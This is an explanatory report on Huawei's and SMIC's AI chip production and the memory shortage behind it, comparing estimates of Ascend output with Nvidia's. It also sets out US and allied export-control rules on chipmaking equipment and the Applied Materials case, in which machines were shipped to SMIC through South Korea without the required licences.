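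Smugglers make up some of the HBM shortfall. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information into one route. A chip design firm makes processors too weak to be useful in data centres, and packaging companies elsewhere in Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. US rules restrict HBM sold on its own, but the restrictions on a finished package depend on its processor, so these packages can go to Hong Kong. Couriers carry them into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp. The investigation relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, and Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the rules.

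Prices are better evidence of the shortage. A Shenzhen broker said an HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Stan reports that Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on South Korean memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. In September, Reuters' sources said Huawei had raised the indicated price of an Ascend 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the older 910C had sold out in China by August.

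### What Huawei is making in 2026

Huawei responded to the shortage by selling the 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR handles prefill, the stage in which an AI model processes the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of computation but relatively little memory traffic. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory common in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. The 950DT handles decode, the stage in which the model generates its answer piece by piece, and it needs HBM because the model must keep rereading its stored data.

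| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned or actual start | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Late 2026 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | 96 or 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s |
| Peak computing speed | 800 TFLOPS (16-bit) | 1,000 TFLOPS (8-bit) | 1,000 TFLOPS (8-bit) |
| Computing power relative to an H100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Epoch AI converts Ascend chips into H100-equivalents, a common unit for adding up different chips, by comparing each chip's speed in TFLOPS (trillions of calculations a second) with the H100's. Chips calculate faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so each comparison uses the same number of bits for both chips. Epoch AI compares the 910C with the H100 at 16 bits (800 against 989 TFLOPS) and the 950 with the H100 at 8 bits (1,000 against 1,979 TFLOPS).

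Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, based on how much of each kind of memory Huawei could get and which chips could use each kind.

| Memory | Chip | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 350,000 |
| Chinese HBM, from CXMT and the smaller XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
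| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The last column applies the ratios above to Epoch AI's unit counts. It adds up to 890,000, close to the institute's own total of 880,000. Chips with foreign HBM make up about a third of the units but 44 per cent of the computing power, so Huawei will lose a disproportionate amount of computing power when the stockpile runs out.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia is on course to make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the computing power, so their combined computing power would be under 4 per cent of Nvidia's total. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure rises only to 6 per cent.

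Some of the inputs are uncertain. The figure of 750,000 950PRs comes from Huawei's own plan. Epoch AI calls the smuggling figure highly speculative. It is based on unusual increases in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, converted to gigabytes at $15 each. If the broker's $4,000 unit is a 24-gigabyte stack, the street price is now about $167 per gigabyte. Smugglers' margins account for some of the difference between the two prices, but the distributors' extra revenue may still have come from much less memory than Epoch AI assumed.

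The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks too high. The 950DT needs HBM3-class memory or better, and as of late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. If Huawei makes none of these chips in 2026, its estimated output falls by about 120,000 H100-equivalents, to roughly 760,000, or 3.3 per cent of Nvidia's.

SMIC's capacity hardly limits these totals. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, and if 75 per cent of chips survive packaging, 1.07 million 950s need about 3,700 wafers a month. If SMIC also made every die for the 430,000 910Cs, it would need another 4,500 a month. Together that is about 8,200 wafers a month, less than half the lowest published ceiling for China's advanced output. But the rationing of SMIC's capacity suggests that wafers are still scarce for other designers.

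### Other counts of Huawei's output

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's production capacity for AI chips that year was "at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported the figure as just 200,000. Kessler also warned Congress against a "false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly.

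Other figures for 2025 were much higher. The Financial Times reported a plan for 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs. According to TechNode, Mizuho predicted shipments of 700,000 Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues predicted 805,000, and Epoch AI later estimated about 800,000.

Much of the gap between Kessler's figure and the later ones probably comes from the dies that TSMC had made for Huawei. Patel and colleagues counted these, but an estimate of Chinese production capacity might leave them out. SMIC alone would need about 2,800 wafers a month to supply the dies for 200,000 910Cs, assuming a 20 per cent yield and 75 per cent packaging survival. That is a believable allocation for early 2025, when SMIC was still expanding and favoured phone chips. But 200,000 was almost certainly far too low as a forecast of Huawei's sales. Patel and colleagues rejected it, arguing that SMIC could make more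 than a million dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity.

Chip counts also don't show how much silicon is used, because a 910C contains two dies and a 910B contains one. The plan reported by the Financial Times, for 400,000 chips, would use 500,000 dies. The forecast by Patel and colleagues has twice as many chips but would use nearly three times as many dies, about 1.46 million, because most of its chips are 910Cs.

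The forecasts for 2026 disagree in a similar way. *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (RCR Wireless, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across all its Ascend models. Within six months of Kessler's testimony, White House officials were weighing an estimate that capacity for the 910C would reach "a few million" in 2026. The estimate influenced their decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the House Select Committee on China. The estimate is reasonable as a measure of logic capacity. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every die. They expected it to make 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone.

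That last range is close to the 240,000 that Epoch AI expects from Chinese HBM. The two forecasts of total output differ mainly because Epoch AI also counts the 950PR, which needs no HBM, and the remaining stockpile. In 2025, Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading AI models. Huawei partly got around that objection by using the chips with slower memory only for prefill.

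| Source | Year | Ascends | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | 2025 | 200,000 at most | Production capacity |
| Financial Times, in TrendForce | 2025 | 400,000 | Huawei's plan for the 910B and 910C |
| Mizuho, in TechNode | 2025 | 700,000 | Forecast shipments |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Forecast shipments, including TSMC-made dies |
| Bloomberg, in RCR Wireless | 2026 | 600,000 | Huawei's plan for the 910C only |
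| US officials, in House Select Committee on China | 2026 | "A few million" | Capacity for the 910C |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Estimated output, all memory sources |

Estimates of computing power agree more closely. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026) cited figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, or about 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million for the United States. The B300 is much newer than the H100 and has 6.75 times the peak speed of a 950 in 4-bit arithmetic. On that measure, the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate equal about 159,000 B300s, at the top of the think tank's range. Huawei's share is lower here partly because the newest Nvidia chips gain most from 4-bit arithmetic and partly because the comparison is with the whole United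 States.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, said that Huawei's 750,000 950PRs amounted to less than a week of American output after adjusting for quality (Moolenaar, in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*). The figures support his claim, since the 950PRs equal about 111,000 B300s in 4-bit terms and a week of American production at the Institute for Progress's rate is about 132,000.

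### The projection to 2028

Epoch AI projected the output Huawei could sustain using only Chinese HBM. It used SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It assumed that Huawei gets 75 per cent of CXMT's HBM at first and 65 per cent by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers buy more. It also treated the wafer figures as year-end rates and applied its five-month production lag. These two timing assumptions alone cut the 2026 projection by three-quarters.

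On this basis, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Huawei's total is not much more than its 880,000 for 2026, but the 2026 figure includes the stockpile, smuggled memory and the 950PR. Output from Chinese HBM alone is only about 120,000 in 2026, so the projection implies that this output grows roughly eightfold in two years.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over this part of Huawei's output to shrink from nearly 200 times in 2026 to about 100 times in 2028. In 2026 the lead comes mostly from memory, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. By 2028 Epoch AI expects those ratios to be 11 and 9, so the two would contribute about equally. More Chinese memory would then help Huawei less unless its logic also improved, and adding more logic per gigabyte would take more of SMIC's wafers.

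The ratio is uncertain, partly because Nvidia has not settled the memory specifications of its 2028 chips, but Nvidia's lead stays above 20-fold even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more than peak speed for some AI work, and reaches 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

Huawei's output could well be higher, because the projection excludes smuggling and chips with slower memory. Epoch AI tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times its Chinese supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion. That would raise its output to about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. A rough and optimistic calculation for 2030, in which 18 times as many Chinese wafers go to HBM as at the end of 2026, puts Huawei's output at 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is still less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

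### What the paper figures leave out

H100-equivalents measure peak speed, which no chip sustains in real work. According to CSIS, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tested the 910C and found that it gave about 60 per cent of an H100's performance when running finished models. The chip's specifications suggest about 80 per cent. DeepSeek considered the 910C unattractive for training new models.

Software probably explains part of that shortfall. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a mature set of tools, and Huawei's through CANN, a newer equivalent. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Even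 on an Nvidia system, changing only the program that ran the model raised output per chip almost fivefold in one test.

This weakness may shrink. Chinese AI companies that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and fix CANN's faults, and Huawei has published much of its code. The 950 also supports the style of programming that CUDA uses, which should make existing software easier to adapt.

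Huawei comes closest to matching Nvidia in linking chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in a single rack. The Huawei system is faster overall, but the House Select Committee on China noted that it uses more than five times as many chips. This may not matter to a customer, but it matters to China as a whole because the country is short of chips, and linking them does not increase the supply.

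Huawei plans to connect up to 8,192 chips in its next system. In CloudMatrix, every chip can use its full connection speed at the same time, but Epoch AI says Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips. Data going to a distant chip will pass through shared links that may be congested. The system should suit AI models made of many specialised parts, which can sit on different chips and exchange small messages. It will suit other work less well, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much less.

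Chip counts also don't show how much electricity a system uses. A system with five times as many chips needs more switches and optical links, all of which draw power and sometimes fail. The lower efficiency of SMIC's processes increases power use further. SemiAnalysis, in a passage that the House Select Committee on China quoted, argued that China has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints". If so, the extra electricity makes Huawei's systems more expensive to run but does not limit how many it can build.

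A higher reported price has also made Huawei's 950DT compare less favorably with Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI assumed prices of about $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 offered 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing power per dollar and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. At the $37,255 reported for the 950DT in September, the B300 offers about 6.3 times as much computing power per dollar and 1.9 times as much bandwidth. These ratios are approximate because the reported price is for a complete card and the B300's price may also have changed.

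## The US rules that apply to SMIC and Huawei

SMIC needs a US licence for any American chipmaking machine. Since December 2024, BIS has normally refused one at nearly all of SMIC's fabs, even when the machine is for a 28 nm line. Before then, it considered machines for older chips case by case. BIS built up these rules in stages from 2019, and a supplier has to establish in turn what the item is, where it comes from and whose technology went into it, who will receive it, and what they will use it for.

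Suppose SMIC orders an American etching machine for a 28 nm line at SMIC North in Beijing, then orders an identical machine for a 7 nm line at SMIC South in Shanghai.

### The machine

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover American-made goods wherever they are. BIS therefore has authority over both etchers, even after SMIC has installed them.

The supplier first looks up the machine on the Commerce Control List, which classifies goods by their technical features, so the machine has the same classification in both of SMIC's orders. Etchers that BIS considers essential for advanced chips need a licence for any buyer in China. Simpler ones need a licence only if the buyer or the intended use is restricted.

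### The buyer

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List before SMIC. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) required a licence to send Huawei anything covered by the EAR and set a presumption of denial, meaning officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. BIS also listed 68 of Huawei's foreign affiliates, including HiSilicon, because it expected Huawei to buy through them otherwise. In August 2019 it added 46 more affiliates.

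A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which companies go on the list. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company listed.

BIS restricted sales to SMIC in two steps. First, in late September 2020, it told SMIC's American suppliers by letter that goods sent to SMIC might be put to military use and that they now needed licences for certain items. BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter without publishing a rule, but the requirement binds only the companies that receive the letter.

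In December 2020, BIS publicly added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List and required a licence to supply them with any item subject to the EAR (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2020). It set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology. Officials would consider applications for all other items case by case.

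The word "uniquely" made a large difference because an etcher that works equally well at 28 nm and 7 nm is not uniquely required for either. Under the wording of the listing, both of SMIC's orders therefore qualified for case-by-case review. Officials could still refuse the machine for the 7 nm line, but the stated policy did not call for refusal. The law firm Dorsey's *US Govt Sanctions Chinese and Russian Entities* (2021) pointed out that SMIC could keep importing American technology for older chips and might already own much of what it needed for newer ones.

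According to Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist*, the licence requirement applies whenever a listed company is the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user, even if it never takes possession of the goods. SMIC therefore could not avoid the requirement by having an agent place the order.

### The chips the fab makes

In October 2022 BIS added a control that depends on what a factory makes and applies to any company in China, whether or not it is on the Entity List. The current rule, *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a supplier to get a licence for any item under the EAR if it knows the item will help make chips at a Chinese facility that produces advanced ones. Logic chips count as advanced if they meet the 16 or 14 nm threshold described earlier. BIS presumes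 denial when the buyer is headquartered in China.

This was the first published rule to treat the two etchers differently. The etcher for SMIC South now faced a presumption of denial, while the one for SMIC North could still get case-by-case review if that fab made no chips at 14 nm or below.

The control applies to the whole building, so if SMIC ran 28 nm and 7 nm lines under one roof, an etcher for either line would count as equipment for an advanced fab. Suppliers cannot avoid the control by not asking what a fab makes, because "knowledge" includes having reason to know. If a supplier cannot find out what a fab makes, it still needs a licence for most chipmaking equipment.

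SMIC also cannot lawfully buy the etcher for 28 nm production and then move it to the 7 nm line without a licence. BIS defines a transfer within a country as a change in the end user or the end use, so the rule applies even though SMIC still owns the machine. SMIC does not need a licence to move the etcher from a warehouse to the fab it was always meant for, because neither the end user nor the end use changes.

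Packaging and testing do not count as production under this control unless they change a chip's technology level. It is unclear whether this exemption covers Huawei's LogicFolding, because the wafers are bonded after their transistors are made, but Huawei compares the result with a newer node. A supplier that is unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The exemption does not lift the restrictions that come with SMIC's own listing, so the question matters mainly for unlisted packaging companies.

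BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also required "U.S. persons", including citizens, permanent residents and American companies, to get a licence before supporting the production of certain chips in China, even if the machines involved fell outside US law. Equipment makers pulled American staff out of Chinese fabs within days. A year later BIS exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries, but an American engineer employed by SMIC would still need a licence to help run its 7 nm line.

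### The 2024 changes for older lines

On 2 December 2024, BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) removed most of the remaining difference between the two orders by replacing SMIC's 10 nm test with a presumption of denial for all items. Case-by-case review remains only for equipment used on 200 mm (8-inch) wafers at a fab of that size. SMIC makes 28 nm chips on 12-inch wafers, so the exception does not cover equipment for making them.

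The new policy names SMIC North, SMIC South and another Beijing subsidiary. Seven other SMIC companies, including those in Shenzhen and Tianjin, are under a slightly milder version. BIS still presumes it will deny licences to supply them, but it will consider a machine case by case if a foreign-made one does the same job and needs no US licence. An American supplier could therefore argue for a licence to sell an ordinary etcher to SMIC's Shenzhen fab by showing that a Japanese competitor was free to sell an equivalent one.

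| Rule | Ordinary US etcher for a 28 nm line at SMIC North | Same etcher for a 7 nm line at SMIC South |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2020 | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| September 2020 letters | Licence, if the supplier received a letter | Same |
| December 2020 listing | Licence, case by case | Licence, case by case |
| October 2022 end-use control | Licence, case by case | Licence, presumption of denial |
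| December 2024 changes | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |

In the same package, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) told suppliers to treat two connected buildings as one advanced facility if wafers could pass between them during production, unless they could show otherwise. McCaul had complained about the wafer bridge at SMIC South a month earlier. The rule also made it a warning sign if an older fab ordered equipment designed for advanced chips, or if a supplier was asked to service a machine that someone had upgraded after export.

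BIS added 140 companies and institutes to the Entity List on the same day. They included SMIC's research subsidiary in Shanghai and a Beijing technology centre. BIS accused both of buying or trying to buy American tools that could support advanced production at listed companies. It listed another group, including the chipmaker SwaySure and the equipment maker SiCarrier, because it saw a significant risk that they would help Huawei develop advanced chip production.

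BIS made an exception for one new entry, Wuhan Xinxin (XMC), which Epoch AI expects to make memory for Huawei. XMC can receive some older types of equipment without individual licences, but the supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation and confirm each year that the equipment is not making advanced chips.

### Foreign machines with American technology

SMIC could try to avoid all this by ordering an etcher from a company outside the United States. The foreign direct product rules exist to stop that. Since December 2024 a foreign-made machine can fall under US law through a long chain of production:

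1. An equipment maker uses American technology or software to develop a chipmaking tool.
2. A foundry in Taiwan uses that tool to make a simple control chip.
3. A company in Singapore builds the control chip into an etcher.
4. The Singaporean company sells the etcher to SMIC.

The etcher may contain no American parts, but nearly every modern etcher contains a chip. BIS tells exporters to suspect that any listed type of machine with at least one chip meets the technology test, because American tools are so common in the world's fabs.

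One version of this rule covers the most sensitive equipment bound for anywhere in China. The other covers a much wider range of equipment, including many ordinary machines, but only when the buyer is one of 16 organisations that BIS marked with a "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, including SMIC, SMIC North and SMIC South. BIS also removed the usual allowance for small amounts of American content where the machine contains an American chip.

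As written, the Footnote 5 rule covers Chinese equipment. If a Chinese company sells SMIC an etcher containing a chip made with American tools, the sale needs a US licence even though the machine never leaves China. BIS has few ways to enforce this against a seller with no business abroad. It has more influence over the parts, because it also requires licences for many components used in Chinese chipmaking equipment.

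Companies in Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries are largely exempt from both versions when they ship from their home countries. BIS justified the exemption by noting that these governments can control the equipment themselves.

A foreign direct product rule has applied specifically to Huawei since 2020. The version that BIS (2020) published that May ended TSMC's sales to Huawei but still let Huawei buy other companies' standard chips. In August BIS dropped the condition that Huawei had designed the chip, so the rule now covers almost any chip made with American tools if Huawei is a party to the sale.

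### Chips that SMIC makes for Huawei

The August 2020 rule also applies to SMIC's deliveries. SMIC needs a US licence before it can deliver to Huawei a Kirin phone processor or an Ascend die made in Shanghai on American etchers. This requirement predates the May 2025 guidance on Ascend chips, which warned others what could happen if SMIC and Huawei had ignored the rule.

The warning is based on General Prohibition 10, a part of the EAR that bars people from buying, using, financing, moving or servicing goods they know were supplied in violation of the rules. A cloud company in Malaysia that had no role in making an Ascend chip could therefore break US law by running one.

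The guidance named only chips in the 910 series, but its reasoning covers any Chinese-designed chip above the threshold for advanced AI chips. BIS measures these by total processing performance, which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. The main threshold is 4,800:

Ascend 910C: 800 × 16 = 12,800

Ascend 950: 1,000 × 8 = 8,000

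Huawei's newer chip is therefore well above the threshold, although it came out after the guidance. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, then replaced that wording with a warning about the risks of using them. The warning fits the law better, since users are liable only if they know about the violation, but customers outside China still have good reason to avoid the chips.

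Since December 2024, BIS has also controlled stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, according to WorldECR (2024). Each stack in a 910C delivers about 400 gigabytes a second, so it would need an area of at least 200 square millimetres to stay within that limit. HBM stacks are only a little over half that size, so those in the 910C exceed it.

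BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM. The old definition was based on the size of the circuit features, so memory makers could stay outside it while fitting in more data through better cell designs or stacking. The new definition is based on cell area and density. A Chinese fab that makes DRAM for HBM can now count as advanced even if its features are no smaller than before.

BIS later added checks on foundries' customers (BIS, 2025). It tightened these checks in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

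### Subsidiaries that BIS has not named

The Entity List applies only to the parties it names. A supplier does not need a licence to sell to a new SMIC subsidiary merely because SMIC owns it, although the control on advanced fabs still applies. BIS tried to close this gap on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. The rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties, alone or together, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

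BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, after about six weeks, as part of a trade deal with China. Egan, Fisch and colleagues warned companies in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) that the rule would return automatically a year later unless BIS acted. BIS then extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China matched this by extending its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

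Even if it were in force, the rule would miss some of the most important companies. SMIC will own only 41.6 per cent of SMIC South after the latest funding round. BIS has listed SMIC South by name, but the 50 per cent test would not cover a new joint venture with the same ownership unless other listed companies held at least another 8.4 per cent. The test also doesn't cover a company that works for Huawei but that Huawei doesn't own.

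### Who gets a licence

BIS can still grant licenses under a presumption of denial, and case-by-case review gives it wide discretion. The best public evidence of how BIS used that discretion comes from figures that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in October 2021. They cover November 2020 to April 2021, starting several weeks before SMIC was added to the Entity List.

| Customer | Licences approved | Value | Share of applications approved |
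|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 188 | Nearly $42 billion | Over 90% |
| Huawei | 113 | $61 billion | 69% |

The approval rate for SMIC shows that the listing did not cut it off from American suppliers. The dollar value is harder to interpret because a licence only sets an upper limit on sales, usually over four years, and the supplier may ship much less or nothing. At its 2025 rate, SMIC's capital spending over four years would total about $34 billion across suppliers from all countries, so it almost certainly did not buy $42 billion of goods under these licences. The totals also do not separate machines from materials and software, or purchases for older fabs from those for advanced ones.

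Licence applications to supply Huawei faced a presumption of denial, but BIS made an exception for some goods that supported products below the level of 5G. It granted licences that let American companies continue to sell chips to Huawei for 4G phones and laptops. In May 2024 BIS revoked some of those licences.

Supporters of granting licences to SMIC argued that most of its chips went into ordinary products, such as cars and appliances, during a global chip shortage. American toolmakers also fund research from their sales, and if BIS refuses a licence for a machine that a Japanese or Chinese company can supply, SMIC can buy it from that company instead. A licence also lets BIS set conditions and learn where the machines go.

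Opponents reply that the same etcher is used for both 28 nm and 7 nm chips, and that BIS cannot easily check where it ends up. The 2021 figures show that BIS approved most requests. This is consistent with McCaul's suspicion that approved sales let SMIC stockpile equipment, but it does not show that any licensed machine was moved elsewhere.

The argument about foreign competition is strongest for ordinary equipment, which several countries make, and weak for specialised tools that only American companies supply. The 2020 policy made a similar distinction, but its use of the word "uniquely" meant that it treated too many machines permissively. The 2024 policy is too restrictive because it blocks the sale of an ordinary American etcher to SMIC North even if a foreign rival can sell an equivalent.

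Licence policy can also loosen quickly. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar AI chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Huawei does not benefit directly, because its listing still applies to anything it buys.

### Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese rules

BIS exempts most equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, so SMIC's access to it depends largely on those countries' own laws, which control less than the US rules do.

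| Government | Main reason a sale to SMIC needs a licence | Applies to goods made abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The machine, the buyer or the fab's products | Yes, if they depend on US technology |
| Netherlands | The type of machine | No general equivalent |
| Japan | The type of machine | No general equivalent |
| Taiwan | The type of goods and the buyer's name | No general equivalent |

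The Dutch rules matter most for lithography. The Netherlands has never licensed an EUV machine for China, and in September 2023 it began to require licences for ASML's better immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards. The United States then claimed authority over the older NXT:1970i and 1980i when they were bound for advanced Chinese fabs. A year later the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models. The Dutch requirement depends on the machine's precision, whatever the fab makes, so ASML needs a licence to sell SMIC an NXT:1980i even for 28 nm chips, though the government can still grant one.

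Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025. Taiwanese exporters now need permission to send them goods that Taiwan classes as strategic. Taiwan's list resembles the American Entity List, but it covers a narrower set of goods and applies to exports from Taiwan.

Japan has controlled 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including some etchers, since July 2023. Exporters need a licence to send them anywhere outside a group of 42 friendly countries and regions. The rules do not mention SMIC or distinguish between 28 nm and 7 nm lines, so a Japanese company needs a licence to sell SMIC an advanced etcher for either. It generally does not need one for an ordinary etcher, unless Japan's separate controls on weapons-related exports apply or the machine contains enough American parts to fall under US law. SMIC South may therefore be able to buy ordinary etchers lawfully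 from Japan for its 7 nm line, even though an American company cannot sell the same kind of machine to SMIC North for 28 nm production.

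## How restricted equipment reaches advanced production lines

The best-documented breach of the US equipment rules is by Applied Materials, an American company and one of the world's largest makers of chipmaking machines. It sent SMIC 54 machines through South Korea in 2021 and 2022 without the required licences, knowing that SMIC was the buyer. In February 2026 it agreed to pay $252.5 million to settle the case. BIS and sources who spoke to CSIS say that some Chinese companies not on the Entity List have also bought American machines and passed them to SMIC, but the public evidence for those cases is weaker. Chinese fabs have bought far more foreign equipment lawfully.

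### Why machines are hard to police

The same etcher or DUV lithography machine can often work on either a 28 nm or a 7 nm production line. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, calls such machines "node-agnostic". Banning them across all of China would also stop lines that make chips for cars and appliances, so an unlisted fab that makes only older chips can usually buy them without a licence.

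The supplier then depends on what the buyer tells it about the fab and its owners. A buyer that answers honestly at the time of sale can still move the machine to another line a year later or sell it to another company. Either change may need a new licence, but customs officers don't see the machine because it never crosses a border.

SMIC most needed American machines for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. In December 2024, industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had enough ASML immersion machines to process 85,000 wafers a month at two Shanghai fabs, SN1, which concentrates on 14 nm chips, and SN2, which makes 7 nm chips. SMIC had bought the ASML machines early because it expected Dutch export controls. Yet it was making only about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm because it was short of the American machines.

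### The South Korean route

The machines in the Applied Materials case were ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied built their main parts in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and had long shipped them directly to SMIC. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 machines of various kinds from the company for about $1.4 billion. Most of the machines needed no licence.

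BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes how that changed. In spring 2020 Applied's trade staff began planning to move part of the work to South Korea, in case the US government classed SMIC and other Chinese customers as military users and restricted sales to them. On 25 September BIS sent Applied a letter requiring a licence to sell implanters and certain other goods to SMIC. Applied had made its last unlicensed shipment from Gloucester four days earlier. The day after the letter, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan.

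Applied called the new process a "dual build". It worked like this:

1. When SMIC ordered an implanter, Applied began building the main modules in Gloucester.
2. It sent the unfinished modules to its Korean subsidiary, along with nearly all the parts needed to complete them.
3. Workers in South Korea finished and tested the modules. One type of module needed no work and simply waited in storage.
4. The subsidiary shipped everything to SMIC in China, where the modules joined an outer enclosure and a wafer-handling unit sent from Singapore.

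The first implanter left South Korea in March 2021, three months after BIS put SMIC on the Entity List. By June 2022, Applied had sent 54 implanters, worth $118.5 million. BIS also charged the company with two failed attempts to send more, each involving a $3.9 million machine, which brought the total to 56 violations and $126.3 million.

Applied's trade staff believed that the Korean work had "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign ones. Foreign-made goods can escape US controls if they contain little enough controlled American content, usually no more than 25 per cent. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and employees overrode the block when a machine met their checklist for substantial transformation. But that test comes from customs law and is not in the export rules. Applied had started building the implanters in the United States for a particular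 Chinese customer and had sent almost all the remaining parts from there. BIS therefore concluded that the machines had remained American throughout, which meant the 25 per cent allowance never applied.

Applied had a strong commercial reason to accept the weaker legal argument. It expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year if it could not sell implanters to SMIC, and more than $1 billion a year if it lost all of SMIC's business. SMIC's managers told Applied that a lack of implanters was delaying the expansion of SMIC North, the Beijing subsidiary, and competitors were offering to deliver at once.

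Applied breached the rules, but it is less clear whether it did so deliberately. It created the Korean process only for SMIC and continued to ship implanters to every other customer from Gloucester. But it was also applying for licences at the time, more than 100 for SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022, and BIS attributed the shipments to a misunderstanding of the rules. A civil penalty does not require proof of intent. Applied admitted the conduct, and TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that the company was pleased to have settled and that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their investigations without taking action.

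The $252.5 million penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows, and the second-largest BIS had ever imposed, according to BIS (2026). It is about 1 per cent of Applied's revenue in 2022. The compliance staff and senior executives responsible had left the company. Applied must also audit its exports of chipmaking equipment to China for two years. If it fails to pay or to complete the audits, BIS can activate a three-year ban on its exports.

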